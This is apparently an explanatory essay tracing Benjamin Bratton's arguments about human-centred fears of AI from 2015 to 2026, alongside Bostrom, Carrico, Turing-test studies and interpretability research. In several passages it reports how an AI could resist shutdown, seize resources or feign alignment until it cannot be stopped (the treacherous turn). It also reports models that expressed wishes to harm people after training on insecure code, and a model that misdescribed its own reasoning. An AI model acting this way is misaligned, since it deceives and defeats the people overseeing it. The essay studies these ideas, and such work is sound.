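# Benjamin Bratton on human-centred fears of AI, 2015 to 2026

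## The 2015 essay: a mature AI need not resemble us or care about us

Benjamin Bratton is a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, and the director of the Antikythera research program. Bratton is known largely for *The Stack* (2016), a book about how software has changed sovereignty and geopolitics, which Scannell, in a review for *boundary 2*, called "often brilliant and regularly exasperating". Bratton has also written about artificial intelligence for more than a decade, arguing in particular that people tend to make the mistake of imagining advanced AI as a version of themselves or as something that will take a great interest in them.

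On 23 February 2015 The New York Times published Bratton's essay "Outing A.I.: Beyond the Turing Test". Bratton used the term "anthropocentric fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that advanced AI will be humanlike or preoccupied with humans. A longer version, "Outing Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning with Turing Tests", appeared the same year as a chapter in *Alleys of Your Mind*, edited by Matteo Pasquinelli. Bratton makes the same argument in both versions, often in the same sentences.

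Bratton concluded from that argument in 2015 that an AI could endanger people because it takes no interest in them, even if it does not hate them or want to rule them. His later writing is much more critical of people who expect catastrophe.

### The warnings of 2014

Bratton joined a public argument that had started the previous autumn. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science reported in *Elon Musk* (2014). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In the same talk Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon", which gave Kedmey (2014) its headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit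 that works on such risks. Wired magazine said the gift was meant to keep AI "from becoming evil", a phrase Bratton quotes in a footnote.

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", in an interview reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He argued that an AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. His argument doesn't require the machine to be hostile, but the news agency AFP compared the scenario to the "Terminator" films, in which a computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, in Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). Bratton's essay adds Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, to the famous people who had spoken up about AI.

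Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made the fullest case for worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Bostrom had already set out two of the book's main ideas in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. A brilliant machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a particular island. The name comes from the axes of a graph, along which two quantities can vary freely. The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which goals a real system would have, although Bostrom adds that a simple goal would be easier to build in than a humanlike set of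 values.

Bostrom also argues that most goals give an agent reasons to want some of the same things along the way, which he calls instrumental convergence. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi would have a reason to avoid shutdown, which would end the calculation, even though it places no value on its own survival. It would also have reasons to gather resources, since more computers would yield more decimals, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile where resources are hard to get or rivals already hold them, but he thinks a superintelligence without serious rivals would have almost unlimited reasons to expand. It would then have reason to treat people as possible threats and, in any case, as physical matter it could use.

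The book adds that a system can cause disaster by following an instruction literally. The philosopher John Danaher, in an August 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), retells Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI could tell jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a grin would be quicker. If the programmers rule out interfering with the muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Making the AI cleverer would not solve the problem, because it might understand what the programmers meant and still pursue the goal they wrote down.

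Bostrom also warned against imagining AI as humanlike. His 2012 paper opens with a section on avoiding anthropomorphism, which borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses because the artists assumed that a giant insect would find the same women attractive as they did. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like humans than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an AI need not care about any of these.

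### Turing's game and the need to pass

Bratton traces the anthropocentric fallacy to the beginnings of AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague, with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and send typed answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

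Bratton prefers Turing's odder original to the version most people remember, in which a computer tries to pass for a human. On a literal reading of the original, the computer has to pass as a woman, and Bratton adds further layers, such as a computer pretending to be a man pretending to be a woman. His retelling swaps the players, making A the woman, but his point still holds because Turing's player A is a man posing as a woman. Turing himself soon drops the gender game. Later in the paper he gives B's part to a man, and he assumes throughout that the machine's best strategy is to answer as "a man" would, which in 1950 could simply mean a person.

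The gender version matters to Bratton because of Turing's life. Turing was gay in a country that treated homosexuality as a crime, so he had to pass as straight. When the authorities found out, they forced him to undergo chemical castration, and he later killed himself. Bratton sees a bitter parallel between the demand that Turing pass as straight and the demand that a machine pass as human before anyone will call it intelligent, and he calls both unfair.

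The parallel is limited because Turing suffered, and a program that fails to pass as human does not. Bratton more or less grants this when discussing "Samantha West", a telemarketing robot that insisted to callers that it was a real person. He writes that it could feel no anguish about this, since it did not know that it was not human. It bothers him, though, that people will accept a synthetic intelligence only if it flatters them by pretending to be one of them.

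Turing also anticipated the main philosophical objection, that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. So passing was enough for him, but he never made it a requirement. Bratton's complaint therefore applies to how later readers interpreted the test, and the chapter mostly directs it at them. Bratton calls the game ingenious, notes that most AI researchers no longer treat it as a central measure of success, and objects to how everybody else talks about AI.

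### Aeroplanes, Copernicus and the cost of a flattering picture

Bratton supports his argument with an engineering analogy from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Aeroplanes do not fly like birds, and nobody tests an aeroplane by trying to fool birds into taking it for one of them. He uses the analogy to question why people should build or judge AI by its likeness to a human mind.

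The aeroplane analogy is a good argument against requiring AI to imitate humans, but it offers less guidance on what should replace that requirement. There is no check for intelligence as plain as seeing whether an aeroplane is in the air, which is a good part of why Turing turned to conversation. Bratton offers no substitute test and warns against settling on any definition too early.

Bratton's larger argument concerns "Copernican traumas", discoveries that remove humans from a central place they had assumed, as astronomy and evolution did. Bratton considers these discoveries painful but invaluable achievements, and expects AI that is both real and inhuman to bring another. The chapter opens with a scene from Voltaire in which a philosopher tells two giant visitors from space that their suns and stars exist solely for the use of man, and the visitors collapse laughing.

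Bratton finds a precedent in Turing, who compared religious objections to thinking machines with the biblical verses that people once quoted against Copernicus. Turing's comparison was narrower than Bratton's, since it concerned only how weak such arguments look in hindsight. The next objection on Turing's list, which he called "heads in the sand", is a better match. Turing wrote that people like to believe man is superior to the rest of creation and fear losing their commanding position. He thought this called for consolation more than refutation.

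Bratton anticipates the objection that there is no harm in making everyday AI congenial if people want it that way. Part of his answer is danger, which needs a separate discussion. Another part is that people who look for themselves in a machine will miss whatever else is going on in it. He gives the example of whales and dolphins. They have language, but not one like ours, so for centuries philosophers did not acknowledge their minds or the agony that people inflicted on them.

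The remaining harm is the destructive idea that technology should be our servant. Bratton argues that the present wave of extinctions has less to do with runaway machines than with an old belief that the world exists for human needs, and that the wish for perfectly obedient machines is part of that belief. Bratton suggests that readers who find the wish innocent search the web for "pig decapitating machine". The example is crude, but it shows that a machine can do exactly what its owners want and still be horrible for the pig.

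### A danger without malice

In a short passage on risk that readers often overlook, Bratton writes that the points made by Musk and Hawking "are important, but I fear were largely misunderstood". Rules against harming humans, like those the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots, help only if an AI knows what humans are and what would harm them. An AI could do great damage without any ill will, and Bratton's main example is an AI that follows well-meaning instructions to an idiotic extreme. Bratton concludes that such a system may pose an existential risk "because it is both powerfully intelligent and disinterested in ...".

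Elsewhere in the chapter Bratton calls this kind of failure "artificial idiocy", meaning that a system succeeds catastrophically at its task. He illustrates it with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that has the job of making paperclips and, without malfunctioning or hating anyone, consumes the earth, and humanity with it, to make more of them. He uses "artificial stupidity" for cases where designers deliberately hold a program back so that people enjoy using it, as with a phone chess game that could win every time.

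This is very nearly Bostrom's argument. The paperclip story comes from a 2003 paper by Bostrom, which Bratton cites, and *Superintelligence* is in the chapter's list of references. In an aside about Skynet, Bratton remarks that a malicious AI would fail the Turing test on purpose, since it would have no reason to give itself away. Bostrom had described a similar deception, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to share its programmers' intentions until it is too strong for them to stop. So on risk, Bratton disagreed with films, and with news reports that borrowed from them, far more than with the technical argument. Musk's warning is a harder case because it portrayed AI as a demon.

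Others read the essay differently. Gizmodo presented it as relief from "techpocalypse talk". In the introduction to the book that contains the chapter, Pasquinelli says that Bratton is contesting "hype and alarmism" about AI, and separately gives Musk's warning as an example of Hollywood catastrophism. Bratton himself writes about Musk much more respectfully.

Bratton differs from Bostrom, however, on how much the AI would know about people. His most quoted line is that the worst nightmare may be a machine that does not see us at all, and in his remark about Asimov he likewise imagines an AI that may not know what a human is. Bostrom's AI would know, because an intelligence able to turn the planet into paperclips would need a good model of humans, who might try to switch it off. But it would have no reason to value them, which is a worse problem because teaching it more about people would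 not fix it.

Bratton also leaves out instrumental convergence. The chapter explains how one badly chosen instruction could end in disaster, but gives no general reason why indifferent machines with quite different goals would all tend to seize resources or resist shutdown. Without that tendency, their indifference might be harmless.

Bostrom and Bratton also differ on the remedy. Bostrom's argument leads towards the engineering problem of giving a machine goals compatible with human life, while Bratton wants people to give up a flattering picture of themselves and distrusts the ambition to make machines serve human wishes. The two halves of Bratton's case are partly compatible, since the paperclip maximiser and the pig machine both show that obedience does not guarantee a good result. But if a powerful AI is dangerous because it is indifferent, somebody has to make it care about something,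 and Bratton does not say in 2015 what that should be.

### General intelligence, and a forecast

In the longer chapter, Bratton also takes up the underlying question of what general intelligence would be, and he sets out two possibilities. One is that there is no such thing, only many limited kinds of intelligence suited to particular situations, including the human kind. The other is that general intelligence exists and consists in a capacity for abstraction, which is so general that it does not matter what sort of body or machine carries it out. Bratton follows the philosopher Ray Brassier in tracing abstraction back to very simple organisms that sort their surroundings into friend, food and foe. On either account, human thinking is "special but not unique".

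Bratton then asks readers to see AI as both ordinary and unprecedented. It is ordinary because it joins a range of minds that already includes those of animals, and unprecedented because nobody has yet met a machine with general intelligence. Bratton suspects that people may need the shock of that encounter before they can properly see the range of minds already around them.

Bratton goes on in the chapter to forecast that complex AI, if it arrives, "will not be humanlike unless we insist that it pretend to be so". This claim is stronger than the argument supports. If intelligence does not depend on its medium, an AI *need* not resemble us, as Bratton says in the Times essay, but whether it *will* depends on how people build it. Bratton's evidence on that point is that AI researchers were not trying to copy human minds, which was fair enough in 2015. But a machine might come to resemble people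 without anyone trying to make it pretend. In 2012, Bostrom had allowed for a digital copy of a human brain that would inherit the original's motives. Bratton considers neither that possibility nor a machine that learns from human writing, the kind that soon tested the forecast.

### Carrico's objection

Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, published a sharp reply within two days. *Artificial Intelligence As Alien Intelligence* (2015) appeared on a personal blog and later on the website of *boundary 2*. Carrico agrees that computers have no cruel intentions, that human intelligence is not the only possible kind, and that people have used narrow ideas of intelligence to justify violence against animals and each other. But Carrico asks why, if it is folklore to credit machines with malevolence, it is not equally folklore to credit them with "diabolical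 indifference", and why they should be called intelligent at all.

Carrico's example is a bulldozer that swerves into a crowded street after its driver collapses. The bulldozer is dangerous, but attributing a mind to it would not help anyone understand the danger. Carrico also has the political worry that talk of alien intelligence takes attention away from the people who write, fund, sell and use the software. Carrico blames bankers and regulators for the 2008 financial crash, and says that somebody deploys every weapon, including so-called killer robots. On this view, Bratton's Copernican modesty gives powerful people a new way to disown what they do.

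Bratton can answer part of this. The indifference that matters for risk is an absence of concern for people in whatever steers the system, not an attitude, so even a bulldozer is indifferent in this way. Bratton also spends several pages on the tendency to see minds where there are none. One example is Eliza, a 1966 program that turned its users' remarks back into questions and convinced some of them that it had empathy. Bratton also says that most of the machines people meet will be under a mixture of human and automatic control.

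The paperclip maximiser differs from a runaway bulldozer because it searches for means to an end. Bostrom makes this point, and Bratton mostly takes it for granted. A strong enough wall stops the bulldozer, but a system that searches for means will look for a way round the wall, and will do the same when its operator tries to switch it off. Calling such a system intelligent therefore tells people something practical about how it will behave, whether or not it is conscious. In 2015 Carrico could reply that no such system existed and that AI had a long record of failure, but that reply is no longer convincing.

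Carrico's objection about definitions is stronger. Bratton's essay counts Siri, Amazon's recommendations and high-speed trading programs as AI that is already "deep into the fabric of things", and Carrico says this redeems a failed project by declaring victory. The charge has some merit, because once Bratton rejects the human standard, neither text distinguishes a synthetic intelligence from a complicated appliance. According to the chapter, we cannot yet know where the line falls between general intelligence in a new medium and human intelligence programmed into a tool.

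Bratton says even less about responsibility. In the chapter, Bratton criticises people who swing between believing that they have all the agency and believing that the code has it all, which suggests that people and code share it. But Bratton does not say who should be responsible for the damage when a trading program or an armed drone goes wrong, and Carrico's point holds however intelligent the machine turns out to be.

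## Language models arrive, 2016 to 2022

After 2015 Bratton wrote less about the shock of meeting an alien mind and more about computing as infrastructure. *The Stack* describes worldwide computing as six layers: earth, cloud, city, address, interface and user. In *On Anthropolysis* (2017) he wrote that intelligence is the making of abstract models of the world in pursuit of goals, and that this ability does not set humans apart, since they are only a medium for it. He also raised the possibility of human extinction, mainly from ecological collapse, and mentioned AI only in passing.

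In his 2021 essay "Planetary Sapience", Bratton asked which forms of intelligence a viable future for the planet would depend on. He treated AI as part of a worldwide system of sensors, cables, data centres and people. If AI develops as part of that system rather than as one machine, it matters less whether a single very clever machine will take an interest in us.

### The LaMDA affair

In June 2022 Google put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA, a chatbot. LaMDA ran on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Lemoine believed LaMDA was a conscious, sentient person, and compared it to a child of seven or eight.

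Bratton responded the next month with *The Model Is The Message*, an essay in the magazine Noema written with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. Agüera y Arcas had helped to evaluate Lemoine's claims, as the essay discloses, so he knew the case well but was hardly neutral. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas think that Lemoine was projecting. He asked LaMDA about its hopes and fears, and it followed his lead. But they don't think he was simply fooled the way Eliza's users were in the 1960s. Eliza had a script, while LaMDA composed new sentences to suit the conversation, and it needed some model of what Lemoine wanted in order to give it to him.

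Bratton and Agüera y Arcas call this "mind modeling" and consider it basic to social intelligence, whether in a negotiation or between predator and prey. They also cite the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who suggests that consciousness arose when animals that were good at modelling other minds began to model their own. They argue that a machine could be doing something real and interesting in a conversation like Lemoine's with LaMDA, even if the person talking to it has badly misunderstood what it is. They do not conclude that LaMDA was conscious in Lemoine's sense.

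The transcripts are weak evidence for this, because a system might follow a leading question just by predicting which words usually come next. But later work suggests that predicting words can involve modelling minds. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work for Anthropic, give an example from a version of the company's AI, Claude, that had so far learned only to predict text. They gave it the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. It is hard to see how a system could write this without representing, in some form, what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

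The essay also departs from Bratton's 2015 nightmare of a machine that does not see us at all. In 2022 he described a machine that has "some idea of who you are" and speaks to you accordingly. This brings him closer to Bostrom's view of how much a dangerous AI would know about people. A system that models people without caring about them could deceive them much more effectively than one that never noticed them. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas mention scams and psychological manipulation but do not develop this point.

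### An ecology instead of Skynet

Bratton and Agüera y Arcas use "premature ontologization" to mean mistaking the first or most obvious use of a technology for its permanent nature. A critic starts by objecting to something AI does, ends up treating that as what AI is, and may then dismiss drug modelling, translation or astronomy as distractions. They quote a prominent critic who, much as Carrico did in 2015, preferred not to discuss sentient robots while humans were harming other humans. They reply that they want to discuss both.

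The warning is sensible, but it applies to optimists, pessimists and the essay itself. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas thought LaMDA was whoever its user wanted it to be, with a personality that came mostly from the conversation. That may have been a fair description of LaMDA, but AI companies have since worked hard to give their assistants a steady character, which matters for the 2015 forecast.

The essay then lists seven problems that will arise as machines produce more and more language. Four concern models that learn from other models' output, whether to trust patterns that only an AI can see, narrow training data, and energy use. The other three are more directly about what people should fear and what they are likely to misread.

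The Machine Majority Language Problem describes a world with billions of small AIs in chips everywhere, "more like an ecology than a Skynet". It considers what would happen if machines that use human language outnumbered people by ten to one, or by 100,000 to one. The result might be a burst of invention, but human languages might also begin to evolve partly without humans, and people might lose some of their ability to shape the world on purpose. This loss of control could happen without a hostile machine or a single powerful one.

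The essay assumes that the AIs would form a diverse ecology, but another passage gives reason to doubt this. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect that the world may need only a small number of very large general models. If so, the billions of devices could mostly be running copies of the same few systems. Their small size and large numbers would not make them safe unless they also differed from one another, because a flaw in one model would appear in all its copies at once.

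They use "the Apophenia Problem" to mean our habit of finding patterns that are not there, such as faces in clouds. In extreme cases, people believe that a television is sending them personal messages. Lemoine's case is similar, but the usual correction, that nothing is there, is not quite right, because LaMDA, unlike a television, had some model of the person using it. A user who is wrong about what a chatbot is can still be right that it is responding to them in particular.

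The Fuzzy Bright Line Problem concerns a proposal to ban AI that convincingly mimics humans. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas take the danger of impersonation seriously, but they expect people and machines to combine in so many ways that the line will get harder to draw. They are probably right about people who write with an AI's help. But a ban could still be useful, since a chatbot that tells a stranger it is a person would violate almost any version of it.

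The seven problems do not include the danger from an indifferent AI that Bratton described in 2015, though he and Agüera y Arcas do not argue against that danger.

### The Antikythera program

In October 2022 the Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, launched Antikythera, Bratton's program on the philosophy of computation. It is named after an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of heavenly bodies. In a launch interview, *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, Bratton distinguished technologies that mainly change the world from those that reveal how it works. He thinks computing does both, and said that supercomputer simulations revealed climate change to scientists. He also complained that people had turned computing into a giant slot machine, and suggested that it suffers from too much human-centred design.

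The program began with five research areas:

- Synthetic Intelligence is about artificially composed intelligent systems, including mixtures of human and machine thinking, and started with language models.
- Hemispherical Stacks is about the division of the world's computing among rival powers.
- Recursive Simulations is about simulation as a way of learning about the world, from climate models to virtual reality.
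- Synthetic Catallaxy is about economics, and in particular how computers might change pricing and planning.
- Planetary Sapience is about how natural and artificial intelligence might together keep the planet habitable.

On its *Synthetic Intelligence* page, Antikythera describes machine intelligence more as something that runs through whole infrastructures than as "a discrete artificial brain". Extinction caused by AI was not one of the program's themes, though it had a link to research on human extinction through Thomas Moynihan of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who was an affiliate in 2024.

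Much of the work happens in design studios, where philosophers, engineers and artists develop speculative projects. The first studio ran in 2023 and produced the Whole Earth Codec. Antikythera's *2024 Research Studio, CSM, London* describes it as a massive model, trained on varied ecological data, that would allow "the planet to observe itself". Because the model would learn from the rest of nature rather than from human writing, the project takes up the essay's complaint that training data leaves out nearly everything except a small part of human language.

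Bratton said he wanted projects that left their makers unsure whether success would be the best thing in the world or the worst. The Whole Earth Codec fits that description because it could help people protect forests and oceans but would also give its operators extraordinary powers of surveillance. Describing it as the planet observing itself leaves out those operators, the kind of omission Carrico had complained about in 2015.

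### How humanlike are language models?

In 2015, Bratton predicted that complex AI would not be humanlike unless we insisted that it pretend to be. Two cognitive scientists at his university produced some of the best evidence on this. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to Turing's three-player game. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which one was human. An AI that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen half the time. The analysis covered 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer experiment.

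Some models received only a basic prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
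| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| Eliza | – | 23% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the humans it competed against. In the longer, 15-minute version, GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the same persona, and LLaMa again won 56%.

The effect of the persona seems to favour Bratton, because the models passed reliably only when someone gave them a character to play. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so. However, even the basic prompt told the models to pretend. The experiment compares pretending with and without detailed directions, so it cannot show how humanlike a model is when nobody has asked it to pretend.

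The study more firmly supports another of Bratton's points, that passing as human is a poor measure of intelligence. Eliza did about as well as GPT-4o, and some interrogators judged it human because they did not expect an AI to be rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a model had to hide what it knew to win, which is very close to what Bratton had called "artificial stupidity".

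The results also strengthen the case for a rule against impersonation, since people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots often, were no better at spotting them. But *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study in which a model passed a Turing test in Finland, found that the judges' understanding of AI did matter. Speech is harder to fake, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026) human judges correctly classified about 84% of the spoken conversations between a person and a machine.

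Conversation reveals little about how a model works inside. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the steps inside Claude as it added 36 and 59. One group of steps estimated that the answer was around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

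This looks like a small example of what Bratton forecast, because the model learned how to explain addition from human writing but developed its own way of doing it. The method is less alien than it first looks, though, since plenty of people do sums in their heads by estimating and then checking the last digit, and people also give neat but wrong accounts of their own thinking. Kantamneni and Tegmark give a better example for Bratton in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by rotating around it, much as one adds hours on a clock face, which is a method nobody learns at school.

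Marks and colleagues argue that a language model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters, real and fictional, because it has to predict what they will say and do. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. So we can predict what an assistant will do by asking what sort of person would behave as the assistant does in its training examples.

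They use this idea to explain an odd experimental result. Researchers trained models to supply insecure computer code in response to ordinary requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the two behaviours have no obvious technical connection. They reason that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training made the assistant more like such a person. The wider change did not appear when the training requests openly asked for insecure code, since supplying what somebody has asked for is no sign of malice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds more direct evidence. Researchers trained models on stories about human characters, and the assistants picked up some of the characters' traits.

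Some of this likeness seems to have appeared without anyone insisting on it, which is the harder problem for Bratton. Claude sometimes writes about "our ancestors" when explaining human biology. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did, which a developer would not want. Anthropic acknowledges in *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, that it trains Claude to be warm and conversational. But Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly encourage it to express frustration or distress.

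The forecast seems wrong about how language models behave and partly right about what goes on inside them. Bratton could reply that a machine trained to continue human writing has been pretending all along, but then any humanlike machine would count as pretending, and the forecast would be almost impossible to refute. It may still hold for other kinds of AI. If language models are humanlike because they learned from human text, a system like the Whole Earth Codec would have far fewer human characters to draw on.

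Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. On one view, the underlying network has its own aims and is only playing the assistant. On another, the network only simulates the character, and any goals belong to the character. If the first view is right, Bratton's 2015 warning would apply to language models after all, because a friendly and convincing personality could hide something indifferent to people.

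Marks and colleagues give an example that recalls the arguments of 2015. Researchers wrote the start of a sentence about a secret goal into Claude Opus 4's reasoning, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training had given Claude any such goal. They think it drew on familiar stories about AI, of which Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is one of the best known. They therefore recommend adding better examples of AI characters to the training data. Bratton had objected to such stories because they mislead people about machines, and they now seem able to influence how the machines behave as well.

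## Against alignment and doom, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, after ChatGPT's success put warnings of an AI catastrophe on front pages, Bratton began to argue directly with the people who fear one. On 28 June he gave a lecture at Central Saint Martins, an art and design college in London. The art platform e-flux had announced the lecture in *After Alignment* (2023). Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. Bratton asked whether it was "a useful tactic for design, or a dubious metaphysics", and answered that it can be either. The lecture was much more careful than the essay he published in Noema a year later, which treats most opinions about AI, including the expectation of extinction, as forms of grief.

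### Too human and not human enough

In the lecture, which Antikythera published in full, Bratton says that popular writers on AI ethics think AI simply reflects the unequal societies that produce it. Popular writers on alignment, he says, think AI is dangerous because it departs so far from human values, and that people must tie it to those values to be safe. He thinks both groups judge AI by its likeness to humans.

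The two complaints are compatible, though. A hiring program could learn to reject women by copying past human decisions, yet have no concern for the applicants and no capacity to feel bad about its prejudice. Bratton grants that AI can be both like and unlike us, and calls his own contrast a cartoon. He also says he is describing the populist version of alignment rather than the serious research, a qualification he did not repeat in 2024.

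Bratton uses "reflectionism" for the view that AI does or should mirror humans or their society. He accepts that AI partly reflects the cultures that made it, but denies that this is all it does. He also denies that making AI resemble us, admire us or obey us would be enough to secure a good future.

One of Bratton's examples of reflectionism is the prudishness of chatbots. Companies worried about their brands have trained language models to avoid sex and violence, two subjects that shaped the evolution of animal intelligence. Bratton expects strange results from a machine intelligence that cannot discuss them. He may be right, but the example is odd, because refusing to discuss sex makes a chatbot less like a human.

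### Resemblance below the surface

Bratton then concedes, as he had not in 2015, that AI and animal brains have a deep similarity. He calls it "biomorphism", because it concerns how brains work and not how thinking feels. He distinguishes it from a shallow anthropomorphism, the demand that AI appear to think the way people believe they think. In one of his examples, research on how AI systems detect edges in images led scientists to a previously unidentified mechanism in the human brain that does much the same job. He also compares a language model's repeated predictions with those that neurons make. Critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability. Bratton answers that parrots are clever and that people are stochastic parrots too.

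The distinction is useful and fits Claude's addition, where the likeness to people was shallow in the explanation and deeper in the working. But the comparison with neurons needs more detail to be convincing. A weather model also predicts one step at a time and feeds each result into the next, and nobody thinks it works like a brain.

Biomorphism is also hard to reconcile with Bratton's 2015 forecast that any human likeness in AI would be a pretence. He now says the likeness between language models and neurons "was not the plan".

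Bratton can still say that a machine might work like a brain without holding human values, and he suspects that this possibility is what really makes people uneasy. It should make them uneasy, because it is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, one of the main reasons for working on alignment.

### Alignment in both directions

Bratton supports what he calls lower-case alignment, the practical work of getting a system to do what people intend. Upper-case Alignment is the larger belief that human values, as we now understand them, should set the long-term direction of machine intelligence. He thinks those values are an inadequate basis for that direction.

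He proposes instead that alignment run both ways, with AI adapting to the wisdom of human cultures and those cultures adapting to what AI discovers. He again uses climate science as his model, because societies had to take in what its simulations revealed. Bratton expects AI to know things that human science has trouble absorbing, and his program calls this gap an "epistemic overhang".

Climate scientists could check their simulations against measurements, but such discoveries may be harder to check. If people struggle to understand a finding, they will also struggle to check it, and it may look exactly like a mistake or a deception. Before a culture can sensibly adapt to AI's findings, people must build AI that reports them honestly, so two-way alignment depends on the lower-case kind. Facts also don't determine what people should do about them. A government can use a simulation to predict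 how far the sea will rise, but not to settle how much it should spend to prevent the rise.

In the lecture, Bratton takes the people he is arguing with seriously. He calls the view that AI poses an existential risk "possibly very sensible", and says public debate has not always represented it as well as it should. He credits alignment researchers with some of current AI's core techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. He describes ethics and alignment together as "necessary but insufficient".

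But Bratton also gives the word "existential" a second meaning. He says AI is both an existential risk and an existential potential because of what it may or may not reveal about what we are, and he sets aside whether it will kill us all. That changes the subject, because a discovery about what we are can only unsettle us if we are still alive.

### The pause button

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not act quickly.

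Bratton evidently had this letter in mind when he mocked a call for "Those In Charge" to push an imaginary red button. He argued that no such button exists, that bad actors would not comply, that some signatories might benefit from being seen to worry and, above all, that there was no "Them" to petition. He conceded that "who is in charge?" was the right question, and hoped that asking it had been the real point.

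The institute did have particular people in mind. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it said that its request concerned "a very small pool" of actors. Few organisations in 2023 had the money and computing power to train a model beyond GPT-4, and the head of any one of them could have stopped its work, but none did. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

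Bratton was therefore right that no pause would follow, but his explanation was inaccurate. Each company could have paused its own work, but none wanted to while its rivals carried on. Governments can sometimes solve such a problem by binding everyone at once, which is presumably why the signatories mentioned them. The Future of Life Institute has since gone further. Its 2025 statement, with over 134,000 signatures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

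### Five stages of grief

In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024), Bratton calls AI a Copernican trauma in the making. Trauma brings grief, so he sorts Western reactions to AI into the five stages that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance.

Denial is the claim that AI is not real or not intelligent, that it is "just math" or hype. Bratton complains that deniers keep changing the standard AI must meet, and notes that people who say AI cannot write a great opera usually can't write one either.

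People who are angry about AI see it as a threat that people must resist. Bratton thinks this anger often has less to do with what AI does than with what it means, as when a crowd in San Francisco set fire to a driverless car. Some of the anger is more practical. *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?*, a Cybernetic Forests reply to another of Bratton's texts, traces much of the anger online to illustrators and writers who fear for their careers after companies used their work to train AI.

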